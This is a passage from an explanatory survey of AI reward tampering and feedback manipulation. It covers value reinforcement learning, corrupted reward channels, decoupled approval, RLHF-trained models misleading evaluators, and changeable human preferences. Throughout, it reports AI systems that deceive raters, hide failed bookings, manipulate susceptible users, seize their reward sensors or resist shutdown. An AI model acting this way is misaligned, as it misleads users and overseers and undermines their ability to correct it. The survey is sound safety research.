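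Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money lies one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south, the father is one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step costs 0.1. An ordinary learner adopts the first answer it hears, and gives both careers equal weight until then. A counterfactual learner takes as its goal the answer that would have resulted from a fixed policy of walking to the mother, whatever it actually does. This makes its learning process uninfluenceable. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct:

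| The parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | Counterfactual learner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
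| Agreed, even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner values its own plan at 4.9, because it counts half of the money's value for as long as it avoids asking.

The counterfactual learner does well here because the designers chose a fixed policy that leads to the right person. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. Even for an instruction as simple as "ask a parent", they must define "ask" and "parent".

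### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the ordinary reward signal but has the agent use it as evidence about the right utility function. The agent takes one action *a*, which leads to a state *s*, and then observes a reward *r*. The principal rates the state at its true utility, but the state may include a tampered sensor that shows the agent a different number.

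One of the agent's two sets of beliefs is its world model, *B*. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward *r* in that state. If the sensor in some state always shows 1, *B* assigns probability 1 to observing a reward of 1 there.

*C* describes value. It starts with a probability $C(U)$ for each candidate and assumes that rewards are honest, so $C(r \mid s, U)$ is 1 if $U(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the candidates, this gives $C(r \mid s)$, the probability of reward *r* from an honest sensor. After observing a reward, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

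$$C(U \mid s, r) = \begin{cases} C(U) / C(r \mid s) & \text{if } U(s) = r, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It then values an action by the beliefs it will hold after the reward arrives:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{U} U(s)\, C(U \mid s, r).$$

Without a further constraint, this agent is a reward maximizer. Once it has observed *r* in state *s*, the only candidates left are those with $U(s) = r$, so their average score for the state is *r*. The formula reduces to the expected reward, and the agent has the usual incentive to take control of the sensor.

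Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict its choice of actions. An action is *consistency preserving* if *B* and *C* agree about the reward in every state to which it might lead:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and every } s \text{ with } B(s \mid a) > 0.$$

For such an action, the belief that the agent expects to hold about any candidate equals its present belief. A candidate *U* survives only if the reward is $U(s)$, so only that reward contributes to the sum:

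$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_r C(U \mid s, r)\, B(r \mid s) &= \frac{C(U)}{C(U(s) \mid s)}\, B(U(s) \mid s) \\
&= C(U).
\end{aligned}$$

The last step holds because *B* and *C* give that reward the same probability. Substituting the result into the value formula gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s, U} B(s \mid a)\, C(U)\, U(s).$$

When choosing among the permitted actions, the agent now cares only about the state of the world, not the reward it will observe. It still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. You don't learn whether there is milk by deciding to look inside, but you do by seeing it. Tampering is like looking inside while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

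Suppose there are two equally likely utility functions and two states, one with an honest sensor and one with a sensor rigged to show 1:

| State | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Chance of reward 1 by *C* | Chance of reward 1 by *B* | Value without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Rigged | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the rigged state, the agent is certain to observe 1, conclude that $U_2$ is right, and score the state at 1. By the agent's present beliefs the state is worth only 0.5, and the other 0.5 comes from choosing the evidence. The constraint rules the action out because *B* gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while *C* gives it a probability of one half.

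The agent may also do damage to get such evidence. In the paper's chess example, the agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true function, which scores a lost game at −1, and 1/3 to a function that scores it at 1. Without the constraint, it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1, which it takes as proof that losing was the goal. By its current beliefs, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position worth 0.

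Comparing two probabilities is enough, so the designer does not have to list the ways of tampering or find the agent's beliefs about its sensor inside an opaque world model. The theorem removes the motive to tamper, but the agent may still tamper by accident, and some tampering passes the test. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 is consistent in any state that every candidate scores at 0. The candidates must also score the world rather than the sensor reading.

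### Where the beliefs about value come from

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensors: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The model had ten candidate utility functions, and the agents could go directly to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only consistency-preserving actions, and under most settings these led only to states with honest sensors.

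To apply the constraint, the agent first needed a *C* that matched *B* wherever the sensor was accurate. The researchers gave it two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. In each state, the probability that *B* gives to a reward must equal the total probability of the candidates that produce that reward. This gives a set of linear equations for $C(U)$, and two well-chosen states were enough to solve them. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem in a case where the designers knew all the candidates and knew that some of the evidence was reliable.

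How to specify *C* in general is an open question. The designer could start from *C* and build a matching *B*, but that requires a correct account of how each state distorts the reward. With such an account, the agent could maximize the undistorted reward and would not need the constraint. Everitt and Hutter also leave open what happens if no *C* fits exactly, and how much *B* and *C* can disagree before the result no longer holds.

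The theorem covers a single action and a single reward. For longer histories, Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report turns the constraint into a corruption test, which permits a policy only if the agent's expected future belief in each candidate equals its current belief. They warn that sometimes no policy will pass, such as when the world model can perfectly predict what the separate value module will learn. Suppose the drone has seen the customer's calendar and knows that the honest answer will be "at home", while its value module still gives even odds. Asking the customer would move the module from 0.5 to 1, so the test forbids the question just as it forbids asking the receptionist. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with what it would be under some default policy, which helps somewhat. But if a successor gets better at predicting its principal while its value module stays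 the same, the test will rule out more and more honest questions.

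## Tampering with the human evaluator's feedback

Demski's hard problem of wireheading is to make an agent serve a human's values without giving it a reason to manipulate the human. Value reinforcement learning removes the motive to tamper with a sensor, but the uncorrupted signal still comes from a person, and a capable successor can manipulate that person instead.

The farm machine might change what the farmer wants. It might also corrupt the farmer's feedback while the farmer still wants healthy soil, for example by lying about soil tests, showing only the best field, or stopping work whenever it gets a bad rating. Corrupted feedback is the easier problem to solve because there is a standard to check it against, which is the rating the same farmer would give with full information and under no pressure.

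### The signal and what it stands for

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and an agent receives it as its reward. The box is never wrong, so nobody has to worry about measuring value badly.

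Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even this agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent has to learn from its observations what produces reward, because nobody can give it a complete model of the world.
2. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. Either reward is the number on the box, or reward is the number the camera reads.
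3. An agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as a human will think of both, and it has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test them cheaply by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, and a rational planner will do this if the possible gain is worth the cost.
5. The reward is then 1, as the camera hypothesis predicts. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because the agent only ever receives what the camera reads.
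6. The agent now has a reason to control what the camera sees, and a sufficiently advanced agent will probably find a way to do so and defeat anyone who tries to stop it.

Testing the camera hypothesis can be worthwhile even if the agent initially thinks it unlikely. Suppose 1,000 steps remain, honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%. If the hypothesis is false, the agent loses 0.6 by spending one step on the test. If it is true, the card brings an extra 0.4 on every step, or 400 in total. The expected gain from testing is therefore 4, and the expected loss is about 0.6.

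Replacing the box with a person changes little. Cohen's "ultimate example" of reinforcement learning is a person at a computer who reports how happy they are with the world, and an AI that tries to improve the world by that standard. The hypotheses "the person was satisfied" and "the person typed 1" predict the same rewards as long as the person is well informed and free to answer. In an article for the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers extend the argument to any reinforcement learner that can intervene in its own feedback, under a handful of assumptions. They add that such an agent could always use more energy to protect the camera, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

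Several of the assumptions can fail. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chess boards would probably have a huge bias towards "reward comes from winning", because the alternative requires a description of the Earth and of a computer running the game. An agent that does economically useful work would have much less of this protection, since it has to model the real world anyway. The assumption that testing is worth the reward it sacrifices depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent above looked only five steps ahead, its expected gain would be 0.01 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.02, and it would not run the test. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted planning, imitating humans, avoiding risk and inferring goals from human behavior as possible remedies, but they have concerns about each.

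The most criticized assumption is that the agent will treat reward as its goal. Critics reply that an agent may understand that controlling the camera would bring reward and still not want to, much as a monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful and decline it. Cohen answers that some tasks require the agent to pursue reward. For example, an agent given a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to work out what produces reward and then do it. The critics can accept this and still object that the agent might use reward as a clue about the game while its final goals stay fixed. The argument therefore applies to agents that learn their final goals from a signal, but not to an observation-utility agent, whose designer has supplied the goal.

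The argument implies that more rewards of the same kind won't help agents that do learn their goals this way. They need either a correct prior assumption about where rewards come from or evidence from a different source.

### Rewards that may be wrong anywhere

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reach a similar conclusion by a proof that does not depend on the agent's motives. In their model, each state *s* of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

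$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In a state with an honest signal, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. Another is a real agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, which scored highly and lost every race.

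They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the facts from the start. If no form of corruption can be ruled out, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption function is reversed to match, so the agent observes exactly the same rewards and behaves in the same way. Suppose it earns a true total of *G* over *t* steps in the original world, where the best possible total is *M* and the worst is *m*. In the mirror world it earns *t* − *G*, and the best possible total there is *t* − *m*. Its regrets in the two worlds are

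$$M - G \quad\text{and}\quad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.$$

These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. If the best total is 90 and the worst is 10, the agent will miss out on at least 40 in one of the worlds, whatever it does. A robot that distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead has no evidence that the cake reward is the true one.

Assuming that corruption is rare does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds in which the designers have made some states safe, only a few of the *n* others are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. They show that a reward maximizer can still lose an average of 1 − 1/*n* per step, which is 0.99 when *n* is 100, even if only two of those states are corrupt. An agent that uses the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much.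 This is because the agent gets evidence about a state's reward only in that state, so if the observed reward there is too high, nothing it sees elsewhere will reveal the error.

Their solution is *decoupled feedback*, which lets an agent in one state learn the value of another. Suppose the only two places are a lab and a shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts the feedback it receives there. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the lab and 1 in the shower. Both readings may be right, or the shower's true reward may be 0, or the lab's may be 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about both places from each of them. If it is told "lab 0, shower 1" in both, it knows that these are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both places to be corrupt.

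When at most *q* states are corrupt, an agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, for example, observations from five states include at least three correct ones, which agree and so form a majority. If the agent then acts on what it has learned, its average regret falls to zero over time.

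Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent could get decoupled feedback from stories about human life or from occasional careful evaluations by a person. It could also watch an expert act, although this mostly reveals the relative value of states within the expert's reach. None of these sources is immune to tampering. For example, an agent that learns from stories might find a place where the only stories it receives are about its own greatness.

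The theorem fits a faulty sensor best, because such a fault depends on where the agent is and not on which state the feedback describes. It fits a person less well if they hold the same false belief wherever the agent asks. Without a limit on corruption, the impossibility result applies again, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every observer is corrupt in a consistent way.

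### Causal paths through the feedback

The 2017 model treats corruption as a feature of the environment. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent has a reason to cause it. They distinguish *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in how people specified the reward, from *reward tampering*, in which it changes the process that produces the reward. They divide tampering by its target:

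- *Reward function tampering* changes the rule that computes the reward, which is Demski's easy problem.
- *Input tampering* falsifies what that rule sees, as a delusion box does.
- *Feedback tampering* influences the data from which the agent learns the rule, which is the hard problem.

People can counter reward gaming by correcting the reward function while the agent learns, penalizing each exploit as it appears. Feedback tampering arises when the agent tries to influence those corrections. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a city-management system learns from preferences that residents submit through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon approves all its own actions. In another, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, then asks which of the two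 the user wants.

The paper analyzes these cases with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. For an agent that learns its reward function from feedback, two paths matter:

$$\text{action} \to \text{state of the world} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{feedback} \to \text{learned reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

The user wants the agent to earn reward by the first path, improving the world. The second path gives it a reason to tamper with the feedback. More generally, an agent may want to control anything that lies on a path from its action to its reward, unless every path from that thing to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions. In that case, feedback matters to the agent only because it helps the agent choose well, so the agent wants the feedback to be informative and has no reason to push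 it in a particular direction.

In the paper's grid world, rocks and diamonds are each worth either 1 or −1 to the user, at random. The agent can ask an expert, who reports the correct values, or a fool, who is happy with anything. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond. An agent that asks the expert collects only objects worth 1, for an average true value of 1. An agent that believes the fool collects both and counts their value as 2, although the average true value is 0. An agent that takes all feedback at face value will usually prefer to ask the fool.

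A realistic agent, which scores the future with its present reward function and foresees how a new one would change its behavior, has a reason to avoid all feedback. If an expert and a fool both chase it to give it feedback, it runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it adopts that person's values and runs only from the other. An agent that scores the future in the same way but ignores how later feedback would change its actions has no reason either to tamper with the feedback or to protect the user's ability to give it.

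*Direct learning* removes the arrow from feedback to reward. Reward depends instead on the user's actual preferences, and feedback is only evidence about them, as in the reading of Dewey's rule under which the drone gained nothing by asking the receptionist. An agent that knows the fool approves of everything therefore has no reason to ask the fool, but it does have a reason to repair the channel through which the user sends feedback and to avoid irreversible steps that the user might later object to.

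For this to work, feedback has to meet the same three assumptions that the 2019 paper makes about reward functions, including that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent also needs a correct likelihood, even for feedback that someone has tampered with. An agent that considers the expert and the fool equally credible may ask both and average their answers. The fool then still influences the agent because the agent's assumptions are wrong, even though the agent no longer has a motive to tamper.

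*Counterfactual reward functions*, which Armstrong and colleagues tested on their grid of parents and careers, change a different part of the diagram. They replace the actual feedback with what the user would have said under a fixed, safe policy. The diagram has no arrow from the agent's real actions into that hypothetical world. In the world of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy stays in the left half, where there is only the expert. Once the agent knows the map and what the expert says, it can work out what feedback this policy would have produced, and it then collects items accordingly.

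The hypothetical feedback comes from an evaluator whom nobody has manipulated, so the agent can take it at face value. This makes the method less sensitive to some mistakes about how feedback works. But the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy, and the most useful corrections are often responses to something the agent has just done. For example, a user who sees the machine drain a pond may object to a plan that would never have come up if the machine had stayed in the barn.

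### Asking about actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. Training then makes the action it asked about more or less likely, depending on the answer.

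Suppose the action that the agent carries out, *a*, adds an error *c(a)* to whatever answer comes back. If the supervisor's honest opinion of the other action, *b*, is *A(b)*, then on average

$$E[\text{answer about } b] = A(b) + E[c(a)].$$

The last term is the same for every *b* because the agent drew the two actions independently. Tampering therefore raises the average answer equally for every action and favors none of them. For example, suppose honest work deserves a rating of 0.8, tampering deserves 0, and tampering adds 10 to the answer. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and work gets 0.8. If a decoupled agent tampers one time in ten, the average answer is 1.8 for questions about work and 1 for questions about tampering, so training favors work.

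The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent could alter its feedback by pushing the blocks that carried it. Standard agents learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the task. However, the experiment did not test what happens when an agent can persuade a human supervisor. If an agent's action convinces the supervisor that tampering is a good idea, the supervisor will rate tampering in particular more highly. The error then depends on *b* as well as *a*, and it no longer cancels.

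### Language models and the people who rate them

Many developers train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The ratings measure how good an answer looks to the evaluator.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing. They used a standard RLHF procedure to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was right, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. After training, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The rate at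 which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. Nobody had trained them to deceive, but selecting for approval was enough to produce this behavior, even if the models did not represent the evaluators' beliefs or intend to mislead anyone. The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, but evaluators in practice have limited time too, and the harder a task is, the less they can check in a fixed amount of time.

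Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from users instead of paid evaluators in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. Models trained on these users' approval reliably learned extreme ways to get it. A booking assistant, for instance, learned to hide that a booking had failed.

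In one set of experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The trained models learned to recognize and manipulate these users while treating the rest appropriately. A developer who sampled conversations at random would therefore mostly see good behavior. Using other models as judges to filter out harmful examples during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the experiments are better evidence of what training can find than of how often deployed systems manipulate users.

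A related case occurred in a deployed system in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Standard tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Because several things changed at once, the incident cannot isolate the effect of the ratings as the experiments do.

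*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to when feedback is collected. A customer who rates a shopping assistant right after the conversation is rating what they expect from the product, and what the assistant said has shaped that expectation. In the paper's experiments, RLHF could raise customers' satisfaction while lowering the real value of what they received. The researchers instead showed evaluators a simulation of what would happen after the advice before asking for a rating. Models trained this way served users substantially better in marketplace, restaurant and course-advice settings.

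This is a kind of decoupling, since the evaluator judges the advice using information that did not come from the advice. It works when the consequences become visible. A customer will find out that a television lacks a feature, but a farmer may not discover for years that the soil is failing, and may never discover it if the machine also runs the soil tests.

### When one successor can reach every evaluator

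The 2017 theorem requires more than 2*q* observers for each state, where *q* is a fixed limit on how many can be corrupt. But with human evaluators, *q* depends on how many of them the successor can mislead, so five evaluators are enough only while it can mislead no more than two.

Adding evaluators helps only under certain conditions. If a successor misleads each of five evaluators independently with probability 0.2, it wins a majority about 6% of the time. If the same argument misleads either all five or none, it wins a majority 20% of the time, the same as with a single evaluator. If the successor can mislead each evaluator with probability 0.8, it wins a majority of five independent evaluators about 94% of the time, so the panel is worse than a single evaluator.

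Even without tampering, human evaluators are not very independent of one another. They share habits of checking, such as the simple tests that the faulty programs passed, and training finds whatever persuades most of them. A successor that supplies all of them with their information can also lead them to make the same mistakes. Everitt and colleagues show that decoupling does not help against this kind of consistent corruption, and unanimous approval from misled evaluators would look exactly like that from well-informed ones.

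The theorem's remaining condition is a safe place from which someone can judge. Physical isolation might provide one for a while, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against a more capable agent, so they look for designs that remove the motive to tamper.

It is harder for the successor to tamper with evidence from before it existed. Bostrom proposed that people write down their values and seal them in an envelope. The successor would pursue whatever values it thinks the text describes, and could use any available evidence to work that out. Nothing it does now can change what they wrote. But the people who wrote the text could judge only the situations they were able to describe. If the successor later has to choose between two ways of managing soil microbes that nobody had discovered when they sealed the envelope, it has to infer what they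 would have said. It could ask them instead, but then it would again be relying on people it can influence.

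## Changing what the principal wants

A successor can also win sincere approval by changing what the person wants. A farmer whose preferences have changed would keep a high rating in place after learning the truth, unlike a farmer misled by faked soil tests.

The usual example is a drug that makes people want only the drug. A successor built to satisfy people's preferences could do so very well by handing it out, since one drug is easier to supply than everything people want now. Better evaluators do not help, because they would all correctly judge that the drugged people have what they want. Treating feedback purely as evidence does not help either, because what the farmer wants can change, so it is not a fixed fact to learn about unless someone specifies a time.

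### Scoring the drug

Suppose the machine looks after the farmer for ten days. With ordinary service, each day scores 0.7 by the farmer's original preferences. A day on the drug scores 1 by the preferences the drug creates, but only 0.1 by the original ones. The drug changes the farmer's preferences overnight, so the farmer still has the original ones on the first day.

| Preferences used for scoring | Ten days of ordinary service | Ten days on the drug |
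|---|---|---|
| Those the farmer has before the plan starts | 7 | 1 |
| Those the farmer has when the plan ends | 7 | 10 |
| Those the farmer has on each day | 7 | 9.1 |

The last figure is 0.1 for the first day plus 1 for each of the other nine. Over *n* days, scoring each day by that day's preferences favors the drug when 0.1 + (*n* − 1) > 0.7*n*, that is, when *n* > 3. A machine therefore has a reason to use the drug only if it plans at least four days ahead.

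Even if the machine had complete information about the farmer's present and future preferences, it might still be unable to choose a plan, because it also needs a rule for whose preferences count.

### A model of changeable preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight such rules. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step and a fixed reward function scores each step. They then add the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

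$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step *t* and $a_t$ is the agent's action.

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any step, even one that the person lives through in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent a sober person's opinion of being happily drugged. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have. In such a problem, someone has to decide which $\theta$ belongs in the subscript of

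$$\max_{\pi} \; E_\pi\left[\sum_{t} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob originally values doing nothing at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. As a believer, he values the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Over three steps, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone. Scoring by his final preferences favors converting him even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

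The eight rules and their main weaknesses are as follows:

| Rule | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | The agent gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | The same, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The agent may stop the person from outgrowing them |
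| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | The agent cannot help the person improve on them, and may still cause unwanted changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the agent must leave their development unchanged | The agent can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | The agent ignores later harm and is less capable |
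| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

Some of these rules resemble existing methods. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning often add up clicks as they occur, which is close to real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward because it collects people's judgements after they have read an answer, which may already have influenced them.

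Under initial reward, the agent gains nothing by creating preferences that are easier to satisfy. But if Bob is a believer at the start, the agent will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Updating the agent's goal from time to time may not help, since Bob, still a believer, would ask for the same thing again.

Initial reward can also lead the agent to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He becomes a poet and hates it. An agent that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he now rates each step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the agent.

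Shortening the agent's planning horizon can help or hurt. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems with one irreversible change of preferences, an agent maximizing real-time reward over a long enough horizon will favor the change if the change raises the long-run average reward. The drug raises this average from 0.7 to 1. But clickbait attracts users now and loses their trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

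ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. A policy passes only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one for which no alternative is better under some of these reward functions and worse under none. This rules out the drug, but gives a veto to every self the agent could create. If the successor becomes able to turn the farmer into someone who hates harvests, the rule forbids it to bring in the harvest. The rule therefore permits less as the successor's power over people grows, even if the successor never uses that power.

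A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes scores from different selves can be compared and added up. The original Bob could block his conversion by reporting −1,000 instead of −100, and the converted Bob could raise his numbers in response. The drug example relies on the same assumption, since it compares 0.7 on the farmer's original scale with 1 on the drugged one.

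In the model, the agent already knows exactly how people's preferences change, so better measurement would not remove these problems. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self's preferences should count.

### Serving the person now or the person at switch-on

In clarifying *The Pointers Problem*, Demski describes two compromises. In one, the machine always serves the preferences the human has at that moment, or had a moment earlier, such as when the light now reaching the machine left the human. The machine cannot change those preferences, so it gains nothing by trying.

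This differs from real-time reward. A machine that serves the present farmer scores all ten days by today's preferences, so it compares 7 with 1 and refuses the drug. Tomorrow it will read the farmer's preferences again and make a new plan. It may still manipulate the farmer's future self, but only if that serves what the farmer wants now.

The drawback is that the machine's goal changes whenever the farmer's does. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that serves Alice's current wishes places the order. If she changes her mind every morning and evening, the assistant might empty and restock the freezer every day. Demski accepts this because the machine is only as inconsistent over time as the human, and nobody can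 be fully aligned with a person at odds with themselves. However, if the farmer comes to want the drug for some other reason, such as an unplanned side effect of the machine's work, the machine will supply it.

The protection also depends on how the machine plans. Demski points out that it fails if the machine can travel back in time and change the present human. A commenter replied that this is a problem only if the machine recalculates the human's present values for each plan it considers. A machine that instead takes those values from its record of the present would gain nothing by going back to change them.

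A more ordinary difficulty is that the machine has to find out what the farmer wants now, and asking can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the odds are the same. A machine that chooses the wording of its questions therefore has some control over the preferences it then serves.

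Demski's other compromise is for the machine to serve the human as they were when they switched it on, or just before. This goal stays fixed, and the machine again compares 7 with 1 and refuses the drug. But if the farmer's later wishes conflict with the earlier ones, the machine may resist correction by manipulating the farmer or preventing a shutdown. Demski adds that a correctly working machine will do this only if the earlier farmer would have endorsed it.

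The goal may also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values change through cultural drift, between generations and when conditions shift abruptly, so a system tied to people's past preferences becomes steadily less aligned with what they value now. For example, a farmer who saw a wetland as wasted ground when the machine was switched on might later come to love it, but the machine would keep draining it.

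The farmer could avoid some of this by asking the machine, when switching it on, to respect later changes of mind. But the farmer would not want it to respect a change caused by the drug, so the machine needs a way to tell which changes to respect.

### Welcome and unwelcome influence

People often want their own preferences to be changed by others. A student may take a music course for the credits and come to love music, and a good argument may persuade someone to care about animals. A successor that avoided all such influence would be a poor teacher.

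The mathematics of a problem may not show which changes are welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants more. The states, actions and rewards have the same structure as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but a rule that uses only this structure has to treat the two cases alike.

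One approach is to judge influence by how it works. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for assessing the ethics of influence, counts it as a warning sign when influence reduces a person's agency, removes options, applies pressure, lacks informed consent or bypasses reason. The drug bypasses reason, unlike an argument. But a medicine that reduces a smoker's cravings also bypasses reason, and the smoker may be grateful for it. Similarly, few people object to salaries, although employers use them to influence people's choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also considers harm, dignity and the influencer's intent, and accepts that some acts of influence are hard to classify.

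Another weakness of requiring the successor to use only reasons is that it can choose which ones to give. Suppose the machine knows a thousand true facts about farming and can predict how the farmer will react to each. It could pick the twenty that will make the farmer want whatever is easiest to provide. Each fact might be a good reason, but the machine would still have chosen what the farmer ended up wanting. The requirement gives less protection as the machine gets better at predicting people.

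Another approach is to ask whether the person endorses the change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and emphasize *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as the smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Requiring endorsement beforehand would allow the smoker's medicine and rule out the successor's drug, but it could also rule out the music course, because the student might never have agreed to become a music lover. Requiring endorsement afterwards would allow the music course but also the drug, because the drugged farmer has no regrets.

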